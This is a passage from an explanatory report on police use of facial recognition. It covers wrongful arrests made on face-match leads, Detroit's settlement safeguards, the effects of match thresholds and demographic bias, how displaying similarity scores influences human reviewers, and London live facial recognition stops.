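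Good lineup practice does not solve this problem. In a double-blind lineup, the officer showing the photographs doesn't know which person is the suspect and so can't give hints, but the suspect still looks more like the culprit than the fillers do.

Poor practice makes the result even less reliable. In Robert Williams's case, the consultant had no memory of the thief and worked from a still from the same footage as the probe image. She repeated the examiner's comparison without the examiner's training and after hearing that there was a match.

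The Post describes a worse lineup in St. Louis. Detectives searched with an image of a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, and settled on Christopher Gatlin. They took his photograph to the victim, a security guard with a brain injury who said he remembered almost nothing. The guard put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then became unsure. A detective encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and the guard chose Gatlin.

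This was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after a judge watched the recording of the lineup and excluded the identification. When Gatlin's lawyer questioned him in court, the lead detective said he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect.

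Some officers do not use a lineup. Garvie describes New York detectives investigating a sock theft who texted a witness a photograph of the possible match and asked whether this was the man who often came into the store. With only one photograph, the witness cannot pick a filler by mistake, so even a guess could confirm the suspect.

### How common are arrests on a lead alone?

The Washington Post's investigation offers the broadest view of police practice. Its reporters identified 75 U.S. police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. In 17 departments, the records lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people suggested by the software with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own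 rules.

This shows that the practice extends beyond a few careless detectives. The Post's two-thirds figure is the share of departments in its sample that had made arrests this way, not the share of arrests. Departments that kept detailed records and agreed to share them may also be more or less likely to do this than others.

Police can arrest the right person even without independent evidence. Officers in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests without it. One of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still open when the Post published its findings. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the officers, saying they must be able to "use common sense and available methods". His argument depends on officers being good at comparing faces, but untrained people often do this poorly.

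The Online News Association's *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the Post's work for a journalism award, adds that police often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the faces themselves or showing a witness a lineup. An officer who does either may sincerely believe they had other evidence. This would explain how a department can tell reporters that it never arrests on a match alone while its records contain no evidence independent of the match.

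Police can point to cases in which a lead worked as intended. Federal investigators used face recognition after the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021, and the Post reports that they also gathered a lot of other evidence, including phone location data and social media posts. The inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions. Phone records can place someone at the scene without relying on appearance, so they provide a check on a face match that looking at the pictures again cannot. But few local investigations of shop thefts have comparable resources.

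Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the Post's findings count against the police, not the software, which worked as designed when it found people who looked like the suspects. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, also blames police who treat candidates as probable cause. This may be a fair defence of the algorithm, but it is weak as a defence of assistive wording, because the whole purpose of that wording is to stop police from using the results this way.

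### Why the known cases give no error rate

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom U.S. police had arrested since 2019 because of a wrong face recognition result, according to Reason. Richardson and Dillon are among them. The total depends on what counts as an error. The Post's January 2025 list of eight people included Jason Vernau, whom the software had correctly identified as a man in a bank's security footage, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Yu and Wessler leave him off their list.

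Nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrests per search from this count, because the total numbers of wrongful arrests and searches are both unknown. Most police departments do not have to report that they use the technology, and few keep records of its use. Dividing 15 by a guess at the number of searches would produce a tiny and meaningless figure. Craig once said that the software would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if police used it by itself, but a chief's estimate cannot replace a count of searches and their outcomes.

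Wrongful arrests are also hard to discover. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required authorities to disclose the use of face recognition. According to Biometric Update, an earlier Post investigation based on records of more than 1,000 cases found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Defendants who don't know about the search can't challenge it. Innocent people may also plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, as Nijeer Parks considered doing after New Jersey police wrongly arrested him in 2019.

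We also can't tell from the known cases how many arrests the warnings have prevented. When an investigator reads a warning, checks an alibi and drops the suspect, nobody sues and no newspaper reports it. Wessler's cases show that warnings often fail to stop an arrest, but not that they have no effect. Measuring the effect would require a full set of wrong leads and a record of what investigators did with each one.

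For the same reason, the list can't show why seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. The eighth, Vernau, was white. Higher false match rates for Black faces could contribute, and so could the make-up of the arrest databases police search or the way officers treat the people they find.

### What Detroit requires beyond a warning

Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures. The terms appear in an exhibit to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Detroit's reports still carry the capitalised warning, with an added explanation that any result will be false if the suspect has no photograph in the database. More significantly, specific rules now prohibit several of the shortcuts taken in Williams's case.

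| What happened in Williams's case | What Detroit now requires |
|---|---|
| Police searched with a dark image of a partly hidden face | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and report anything that makes the result less reliable |
| No second Detroit examiner reviewed the lead | A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on it |
| The consultant who viewed the lineup had not seen the thief | Only an eyewitness or a victim who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup |
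| Detectives who knew the suspect stood beside her | An officer who does not know who the suspect is must show the photographs, one at a time |
| She knew that face recognition had produced a match | Police may not tell the witness about the search |
| Police relied on the lead and the lineup | An arrest needs additional independent, reliable evidence |
| A supervisor from outside the detective's chain of command approved the request | Two commanding officers must approve it in writing |

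Detroit police may now use face recognition only to investigate violent crimes and serious home burglaries, so a search for a watch thief would break the rules. Investigators must attach the lead report to any warrant request for the person it names. The report must list the dates of any other photographs of that person in the database, which would have alerted a reader to Williams's newer licence photo.

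The rule most relevant to contaminated lineups is that, before the witness sees any photographs, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence, independent of the search, links the suspect to the crime. This keeps police from using a lineup to build a case on resemblance alone. The policy also bans photographs "derived from facial recognition" from lineups, but that ban would do little by itself, because police can use another photograph of the same person. Bussa used Williams's current licence photo instead of the one the search had returned, and Williams looked at least as much like the thief in it.

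Weak evidence could still count toward an arrest. The form that investigators fill in beforehand lists kinds of further evidence, including DNA matches, fingerprint hits, phone records and "witness statements". A witness might say only that the suspect looks like the man in the video, which is not independent of his face in the way that a statement placing him near the shop would be. The two commanding officers would have to notice the difference.

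These rules have more force than a printed warning. Officers who break the face recognition policy can lose their jobs. The court can enforce the settlement for four years, and the department may not propose weakening the new protections during that time. According to Yu and Wessler, Indiana has since passed a state law with a similar ban on seeking a warrant based only on a lead and a lineup.

There is little evidence yet of the settlement's effect. Yu and Wessler's list includes three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in July 2019, January 2020 and February 2023, and none after that. But three years passed between the second and third arrests under the old rules, so a similar gap now could easily be chance. Any improvement may also have begun before the settlement. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that White announced in August 2023 that police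 would need evidence, beyond the technology, that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

The settlement also required Detroit police to audit, within 180 days, every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face recognition lead. For each case, the auditors had to record whether police had used a lineup and what independent evidence police had, and notify prosecutors if there was none. Such an audit could provide better evidence than a list of lawsuits because it would include the arrests that nobody challenged. It would also give a baseline for judging whether Detroit's officers now investigate their leads more thoroughly.

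## Does it help to hide weak matches or similarity scores?

A threshold removes weak matches before anyone sees them, whereas a warning on a lead reaches an investigator who already has a name. Using a threshold and displaying similarity scores are separate choices, although people often confuse them. A system can hide every match below the threshold and show a score beside each one that remains, or it can return a full page of faces, however weak the matches, with no scores. The threshold determines which innocent people a reviewer has to consider, while a displayed score can only affect how the reviewer judges the faces on the screen.

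### What a threshold removes and what it leaves

Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches, and the wanted person is in the database for 400 of them. Without a threshold, every search returns a list of faces, so 600 lists contain only innocent people. The force then sets a threshold that suppresses 95 per cent of those 600 lists and 20 per cent of the 400 that include the wanted person. That leaves 30 lists without him and 320 with him. The chance that a returned list includes him rises from 40 to 91 per cent, but the force loses 80 chances to find him.

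How much the threshold helps depends on what the reviewer would have done with the lists it withholds. Suppose the reviewer finds the wanted person on half the lists that include him and picks a stranger from 40 per cent of the lists that do not. The searches then produce 200 correct leads and 240 false ones without the threshold, and 160 correct leads and 12 false ones with it. These counts exclude any strangers picked from lists that included the wanted person.

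The reviewer would probably do worse than that on the 30 remaining lists, because they contain the closest lookalikes, which people find hardest to reject. The reviewer may also get used to finding the right person, since most lists now include him. Even if the reviewer picked somebody from 80 per cent of the 30 lists, double the earlier error rate, there would be only 24 false leads, a tenth of the original number.

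The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software that searches the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory searched for pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and teenage police cadets) among about 180,000 custody photographs. The database included the volunteer's photograph in 3,513 searches and lacked it in 3,914. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it would also have returned a list of strangers in every other search.

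The table shows what happened at five thresholds. The last two columns apply the same rates to the 1,000 searches in the example.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | Somebody returned, if the person is absent | Lists with the right person | Lists with only strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 399 | 196 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 398 | 79 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 396 | 16 |
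| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 390 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 368 | 0 |

On these pictures, a threshold of 0.85 removes nearly all of the 600 useless lists and loses only about ten true hits.

The threshold would probably work less well in police searches. The volunteers' pictures were sharp, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, and most showed the face from the front. A frame from a shop's camera would usually give the right person a lower score, so the same threshold would hide more true hits. The Police National Database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, with some 19 million photographs. If every photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2 per cent to about 19 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because poor pictures can also change strangers' scores. The laboratory notes that police may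 have to adjust the threshold to the kind of image they use.

Some lookalikes would pass almost any usable threshold. Two of the volunteers were identical twins, and their similarity scores with each other were in the range typical of two pictures of the same person. A threshold high enough to hide a twin would therefore also hide many true matches.

Some systems always return candidates, such as Michigan's, which returns 243 faces per search. The main argument for this is that results from poor pictures are uncertain. A detective investigating a murder may prefer to have someone check every face rather than miss the killer because of a blurred picture.

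### The dispute over Amazon's default

The ACLU's 2018 test of Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress and led to an argument with Amazon about who is responsible for choosing a sensible threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the ACLU searched 25,000 publicly available mugshots with the default match settings, and the test cost $12.33. If none of the politicians was among the mugshots, the false positive rate was 5.2 per cent at a threshold of 80.

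Amazon blamed the default setting of 80 per cent, since it recommended 95 and 99 per cent for police. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed that 80 per cent was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals". Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Matt Wood, an Amazon Web Services manager, described a similar experiment by the company that gave very different results.

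Amazon was right that a higher threshold would reduce false matches. But the ACLU's test could not show how many correct matches a threshold of 99 would lose, because it contained no correct matches. A police force choosing a threshold needs to know how many false matches and how many correct ones each option would remove, preferably for pictures like its own.

The ACLU replied that most people use the settings they are given. It said Rekognition had a single default threshold of 80 and did not ask users what they wanted it for. It also pointed out that Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions in June 2017 for searching arrest photographs with Rekognition at a threshold of 85. A police force that followed them would have used a threshold well below both figures Amazon recommended a year later. A recommended threshold has no effect unless someone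 changes the setting, but software could enforce it by refusing to run police searches below that level.

All 28 matches in the ACLU's test were wrong despite scoring at least 80, although BuzzFeed's article explained the threshold as "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match".

The errors also disproportionately affected people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress but nearly 40 per cent of the false matches, according to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The system falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 white members. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since there were only 28 errors, and part may be due to the mugshots, if they included more lookalikes for members of colour.

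### Why one threshold gives different groups different error rates

Even in a perfectly balanced database, a single threshold can produce more false matches for some groups than for others. A threshold is a cutoff score meant to separate pairs of photos that show different people from pairs that show the same person. If the software is worse at telling apart the faces of one group, pairs of different people in that group get higher scores, and more of them pass the threshold.

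A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the scores of strangers in group *g* follow a normal curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread. The probability that two strangers from the group score above a threshold *T* is:

$$p_g(T)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

A stricter threshold can reduce false matches in every group and still widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose similarity scores for pairs of strangers follow a normal curve in each of two groups, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average for one group and three above the average for the other. About three pairs of strangers in 100,000 will pass in the first group and 135 in the second, a ratio of about 43 to one. Raising the threshold by another standard deviation makes false matches much rarer in both groups, but the ratio grows to about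 110 to one.

Training may be one reason for such differences. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which some systems did worse on ethnic groups that were missing from the photographs used to train them. The National Physical Laboratory measured the differences in the British software but not their cause. An uneven database can't explain them, because the laboratory used about 30,000 custody photographs for each combination of sex and ethnic group.

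| Group | Somebody returned at 0.80, if the person is absent | Right person found at 0.90, if in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a stranger in about one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database, and in about one in 1,000 for white women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their exact rate is uncertain, but the difference between Black women and Black men was far too large to be due to chance. The rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

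At 0.90, false matches disappeared for every group, but a gap in missed matches appeared. The software failed to find 13 per cent of the Black volunteers, 9 per cent of the white ones and 2 per cent of the Asian ones. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and in those cases a miss harms the person or their family.

False matches directly affect people whose photographs are in the database, who may become suspects, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would top the list if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them and none of those people were in the database. Without a threshold, a white man came first in 47 per cent of searches and a Black woman in 4 per cent. At a threshold of 0.70, only 13 per cent of searches returned anyone, and the top candidate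 was a white man in 29 per cent of those and a Black woman in 9 per cent.

Multiplying these figures gives the risk across all searches. The share of searches that wrongly put a white man first fell from 47 per cent to about 4 per cent, roughly a twelfth of the original share. For Black women, it fell from 4 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, just under a third. The threshold therefore protected both groups, but white men much more. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for could affect the make-up of the lists more than the software's bias did, so even unbiased software would not spread suspicion evenly.

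### The threshold that British police raised and then lowered

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned from an earlier National Physical Laboratory review that their face recognition software more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher match threshold, but reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which gives this account based on council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, dates the reversal to the month after the order. Biometric Update, summarising the police inspectorate's later report, says the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again that month.

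At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. According to the documents, the change greatly reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

How much the forces lost depends on how many of the missing results were right. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that used to return candidates now returned none. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 hid only about 8 per cent of the true hits. If police searches followed the same pattern, most of the 420 lists would have contained only the wrong people. But if poor pictures gave many of the right people low scores, the higher threshold would also have hidden many useful leads. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors reported that both false positives and successful matches fell. That does not show how large each drop was.

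The forces could have settled the question by following up a sample of leads from before and after the change, but inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used face recognition or what it contributed to investigations. A detective notices at once when a search returns nobody, but no one would notice when the higher threshold kept an innocent person from becoming a suspect.

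The Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, hit rates that high occur only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7 per cent of searches for people not in the database also returned somebody. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, police are probably using a setting at which the bias is measurable.

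The Home Office's main defence is the human check. A trained operator must compare the faces, an investigating officer must review the result, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts. Police have also reissued guidance and training to remind users of these duties. These checks rely on people to reject false matches that a higher threshold would have hidden. HMICFRS found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match.

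Even good reviewers may not remove the bias. If they rejected 80 per cent of false matches for every group, false leads would be much rarer, but Black women would still be more likely than white women to be the subject of one, by the same ratio as before. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false matches for the groups on which the software does worst. People usually find faces of another race harder to compare, so many reviewers may be worse at rejecting those matches.

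By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

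Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

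Better software could ease the conflict. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. The right threshold for the new algorithm will still depend on the pictures police submit, so someone will have to test it on real searches.

### Scores without a verdict

When a pair of faces scores above the threshold, a system can show the reviewer the score or only the word "match". The score is more informative, because a pair just above the threshold is more likely to be an error than one far above it. A reviewer who sees the score could examine pairs with scores near the threshold more carefully.

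Mueller and colleagues tested this with two groups of Londoners, 54 who saw scores and 56 who saw verdicts. Each person judged 160 pairs of faces chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Sixteen pairs, or 10 per cent, showed two different people. The researchers told participants this proportion and said that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They showed the system's real output without adding errors, and the system classified all 160 pairs correctly.

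Participants first rated each pair without help, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They then saw the pair again with the system's output and rated it again. People in the score group saw only a number between 0 and 1, and had been told that 0.5 was the threshold. The others saw only "match" or "mismatch".

The two kinds of help improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by almost the same amount. No participant got every pair right, although anyone could have done so by following the system.

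People who saw verdicts answered "same" more readily than those who saw scores, and so missed more of the mismatches. This shift was already visible in the first quarter of the task, even in the ratings they gave before seeing the system's output for a pair, apparently because they had read "match" so often that they expected it. People who saw scores also shifted towards "same", but later and by less.

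Mueller and colleagues then asked another 111 people to judge the same pairs with no system at all. They leaned towards "same" about as much as the verdict group and significantly more than the score group. People may therefore develop this tendency anyway when most pairs match, with the scores reducing it rather than the verdicts causing it. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 had already rated every pair for similarity, and the researchers recruited the three groups one after another instead of assigning people at random.

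The researchers also measured how far each person moved after seeing the system's output, as a share of the distance still available on the scale. If *a* is the first rating and *b* the second, the change is:

$$\text{change}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b-a}{6-a} & \text{if } b>a\\[2ex]\dfrac{b-a}{a-1} & \text{if } b<a\end{cases}$$

If the rating stays the same, the change is 0. Moving from 4 to 5 counts as 0.5, since the person has gone half the remaining way to "definitely same". Moving from 3 to 1 counts as −1.

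In the score group, people changed their judgments a lot when the system's score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close, with a correlation of 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for mismatched ones. In the verdict group, people's confidence rose as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones, so they were overconfident about the pairs for which the system's result was least certain.

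Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score. The lower bias and better-calibrated confidence are good reasons to do so. But the system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether a score helps people reject wrong matches, which is the main purpose of a human check.

### Scores added to a verdict

Eesha Kokje and three colleagues did include the system's real errors in three experiments reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. The system was Facenet, an openly available face recognition network that was about 93 per cent accurate on their pairs. Half the pairs showed white men and half Arab men, but 11 of the 14 errors were on the Arab faces. The photographs of the two groups came from different collections, which may explain part of the gap.

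The first experiment tested whether people adjust to what they are told about a system's accuracy. Each of 94 participants judged 48 pairs of faces without help and 48 with the system's answers in each of three other conditions. Across these three conditions, the researchers described the system as 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy, but the same system supplied all the answers.

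People performed significantly better with the system's help than alone when they believed it was 95 per cent accurate or did not know its accuracy. When they believed it was 70 per cent accurate, the improvement narrowly missed significance. Average performance was highest when no accuracy was stated, but the three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Hiding the accuracy figure would probably do little harm, though these results do not show that it would improve performance.

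When the system was wrong, people scored 19.3 percentage points lower than when it was right. Following the system's advice accounts for only part of that gap. Facenet made its errors on pairs that were hard to classify, and people might have found many of those pairs hard even without its advice.

In the second experiment, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs, one with 50 per cent mismatches, one with 10 and one with 5. The researchers did not tell them the proportions. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people leaned towards answering "match" in the two blocks with few mismatches, as Mueller and colleagues' participants had.

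This is weak evidence that rare mismatches are no harder to catch. The two blocks contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so a single difficult pair could change the result. When mismatches are rare, overall accuracy depends mostly on matching pairs, so a reviewer could score well while missing every mismatch. People did worse on mismatches than on matches in all three blocks. The drop was larger in the 10 per cent block than in the balanced one, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

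The third experiment added similarity scores. In it, 75 people judged 160 pairs. For half the pairs, they saw only the word "match" or "mismatch", and for the other half they also saw a similarity percentage. They answered on a six-point scale like the one Mueller and colleagues had used. The system was wrong on six pairs in each half.

Adding the score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in 88. The whole benefit came from pairs that the system had judged correctly. When the system was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, although this difference was not significant. People were also surer of their decisions when they saw a score, choosing "definite" more often.

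Most of the system's errors had scores close to its threshold, which might have made a careful reader suspicious, but only if the reader knew where the threshold was. Facenet's threshold corresponded to a similarity of 60 per cent, so "match, 62 per cent" meant that the pair had barely passed. Someone who didn't know that might have taken the score as more evidence for a match.

### When a score is useful, and to whom

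The two studies' results are more alike than their recommendations. In both, showing a score affected how sure people were, but neither found that it made them much more accurate. An earlier experiment by Carragher and Hancock, which also added scores to verdicts, found no significant gain in accuracy either.

The two studies differ on whether the effect was good, most likely because only one showed participants a verdict. Mueller and colleagues showed the score alone, so participants had to compare it with the threshold and notice how close it was. Kokje and colleagues showed the score next to the system's verdict. They suggest that a score beside a verdict strengthens people's trust in the verdict, while a score alone makes them evaluate the evidence. Mueller and colleagues' participants had also committed to a rating before they saw any output, which may have made them more willing to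 treat the score as one piece of evidence among others.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A proper test would use one set of faces, including some real errors by the system, and assign people at random to see the verdict, the score or both. Until then, the evidence supports showing a reviewer the score and the threshold without the word "match". This should reduce bias and overconfidence, but there is no good evidence that reviewers would catch more false matches.

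Reviewing a candidate list is a different task again. When Stewart and Kukucka put random scores beside three faces, the scores changed how similar the faces seemed but had no measurable effect on whom people accused. Real scores could be more useful, because the reviewer can see how far the best candidate scores above the others and above the threshold. If the top three faces score 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80, at least two of them are strangers who resemble the wanted person about as closely as the third does.

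The case for showing similarity scores is weaker once the reviewer passes the result to someone else. An investigator who has never used the software may mistake a score for the chance that the suspect is guilty. This was a danger in the Florida cases, where the matches were scored at 93 and 85 per cent. In Britain, the anti-surveillance campaign group Big Brother Watch says the inspectorate found that some officers had treated such scores as entirely accurate.

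An investigator also cannot judge a score by comparing it with one from another system, because different algorithms produce scores on different scales. Some British live facial recognition systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. That threshold is not necessarily laxer than the 0.80 at which the Cognitec software returned a stranger in 2.7 per cent of searches for absent people. An investigator would learn more from the reviewer's written reasons for doubt, such as a blurred picture or a close second candidate, than from a percentage.

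## What happens when an alert must be checked on the spot?

A reviewer looking for the man with the stolen bank card can go back to the footage or ask a colleague for a second opinion. With live facial recognition, the person in the picture is walking past a camera and may soon be out of sight. Before then, police have to compare two faces, decide whether to act and find the person in the crowd.

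### From the watchlist to the stop

The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) run a deployment. Cameras film a "zone of recognition", the area where they can get a usable picture of a face, and the software issues an alert when a face there scores above the threshold against a watchlist photograph.

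Specially trained "engagement officers" look at the two pictures and decide whether the match is "viable" and what to do about it. An operator supports them by watching the footage in real time. The software blurs the faces of everyone who has not triggered an alert.

If the officers think the match is viable, they stop the person and ask who they are. This is the first check that can use evidence other than the two pictures, such as a passport or a tattoo outside the frame. But it takes place after the stop has begun, so an officer who is unsure about a match has a reason to stop the person to find out. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a similar procedure, in which officers assessed each alert and then "engaged the individual to verify" it. An alert there is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, but it can be enough for an officer to start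 a conversation with the person.

### What researchers saw in the vans

For *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes watched how operators responded to alerts during early police trials. They spent 35 hours at deployments in South Wales and more than 50 in London, much of that time in surveillance vans.

Operators in South Wales rejected most of the alerts they checked. Around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the software issued 2,632 alerts and operators judged only 78 credible, or 3 per cent. Many of the watchlist pictures were of poor quality. At later events up to March 2018, operators judged 80 of 268 alerts credible, or 30 per cent. By then the force had a better algorithm, and over time it raised its match threshold from 0.55 to 0.59. These figures do not show how often the operators were right.

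In London, the researchers could compare the operators' judgements with the identity checks that followed.

| London deployments, 2018–2019 | Alerts | Judged credible | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford (two) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho (two) | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Romford (two) | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

The article's text gives slightly different totals, with 26 credible alerts out of 42. Either way, only about a third of the alerts that operators judged credible proved correct. A few of the others may also have been correct, because officers can lose a person in the crowd before checking their identity. If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, the operators' review raised the share of correct matches from 21 to 33 per cent.

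At one Soho deployment, an operator tried to radio colleagues to intercept a man, but neither the radio nor a mobile tablet worked, so he ran after the man, who by then had crossed almost all of Leicester Square. The decision to pursue him had been nearly instant. When people looked at the pictures again, they saw that the man on the watchlist had moles, the man in the square did not, and their eyes were different colours. Laboratory participants, who did not have to pursue anyone, also relied more on the system's answer when they saw faces for only two seconds.

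Moving officers further from the camera gives them more time to compare the faces, but also makes the person easier to lose. In Stratford, officers stood close to the cameras. An alert linked a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences, but she disappeared into a busy shopping centre before they could reach her. They eventually found her and established that she was the wrong person.

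In training, South Wales police told operators to ignore the similarity scores and look at the faces. Operators often read the scores aloud anyway, especially high ones. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards stopping someone. Whenever London operators disagreed about whether to intervene, they intervened, so one operator's doubts did not protect the person in the picture. In South Wales, disagreements did not always lead to an intervention.

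Mood and expectations probably also mattered. One Met officer said at a briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Hours could pass without an alert, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that bored operators may have welcomed one as a chance to act. But one operator in South Wales grew frustrated with wrong alerts and began to trust the system less, and London operators rejected slightly more alerts after they had first judged one to be wrong.

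Fussey and colleagues propose the name "assisted" facial recognition, because people choose the watchlist, set the threshold and decide whom to stop. Vendors and police use similar wording to reassure the public that a human is in charge. In the researchers' less reassuring account, British police have long been able to treat recognising someone as grounds for suspicion, but now the software, not the officer, does the recognising, and the officer starts from the suspect it suggests.

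These are small numbers from six London deployments with older software, so they aren't reliable error rates for today's systems. They are still valuable because police statistics rarely include how operators reach a decision.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a group that works to keep young people away from knife crime. Near London Bridge station, the Met's face recognition system matched him with his brother, who was on bail over a suspected serious assault on Thompson.

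Officers told Thompson he was wanted. He later recalled in an interview that when he asked what for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist. They questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. They held him for almost 30 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge*.

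Ball reports that pictures of Thompson's passport on his phone finally satisfied the officers, but Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough" to convince them the technology was wrong. Both accounts could be true if the officers took a long time to accept what he showed them.

The officers noticed that something was wrong, even though a brother is probably about as hard a lookalike as a reviewer will meet. That would count as a success in a laboratory experiment, but here their doubt did not end the street encounter, and Thompson had to prove that he was not the person the system had matched him to.

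Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court in May 2024. The force reviewed its policy, published a new one that September, and paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants withdrew their original complaint and challenged the new policy. On 21 April 2026, the High Court ruled against them.

The ruling has little bearing on how well officers check alerts. The claimants argued that the policy left individual officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for, and the judges found its limits clear enough. Nobody asked them to decide whether scanning crowds was proportionate, and they stressed that they were not judging the technology's merits. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

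Thompson announced on the day of the ruling that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* asked supporters to help pay for the appeal. Parliament may change the rules in the meantime. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported that the government was planning a specific law and a regulator that could pause deployments.

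### Three million faces and ten false alerts

The Met's recent figures are far better than those from its trials. Its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 attributes 962 arrests to live facial recognition (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned. If each arrest followed a correct alert, no more than about 1 per cent of the alerts were false.

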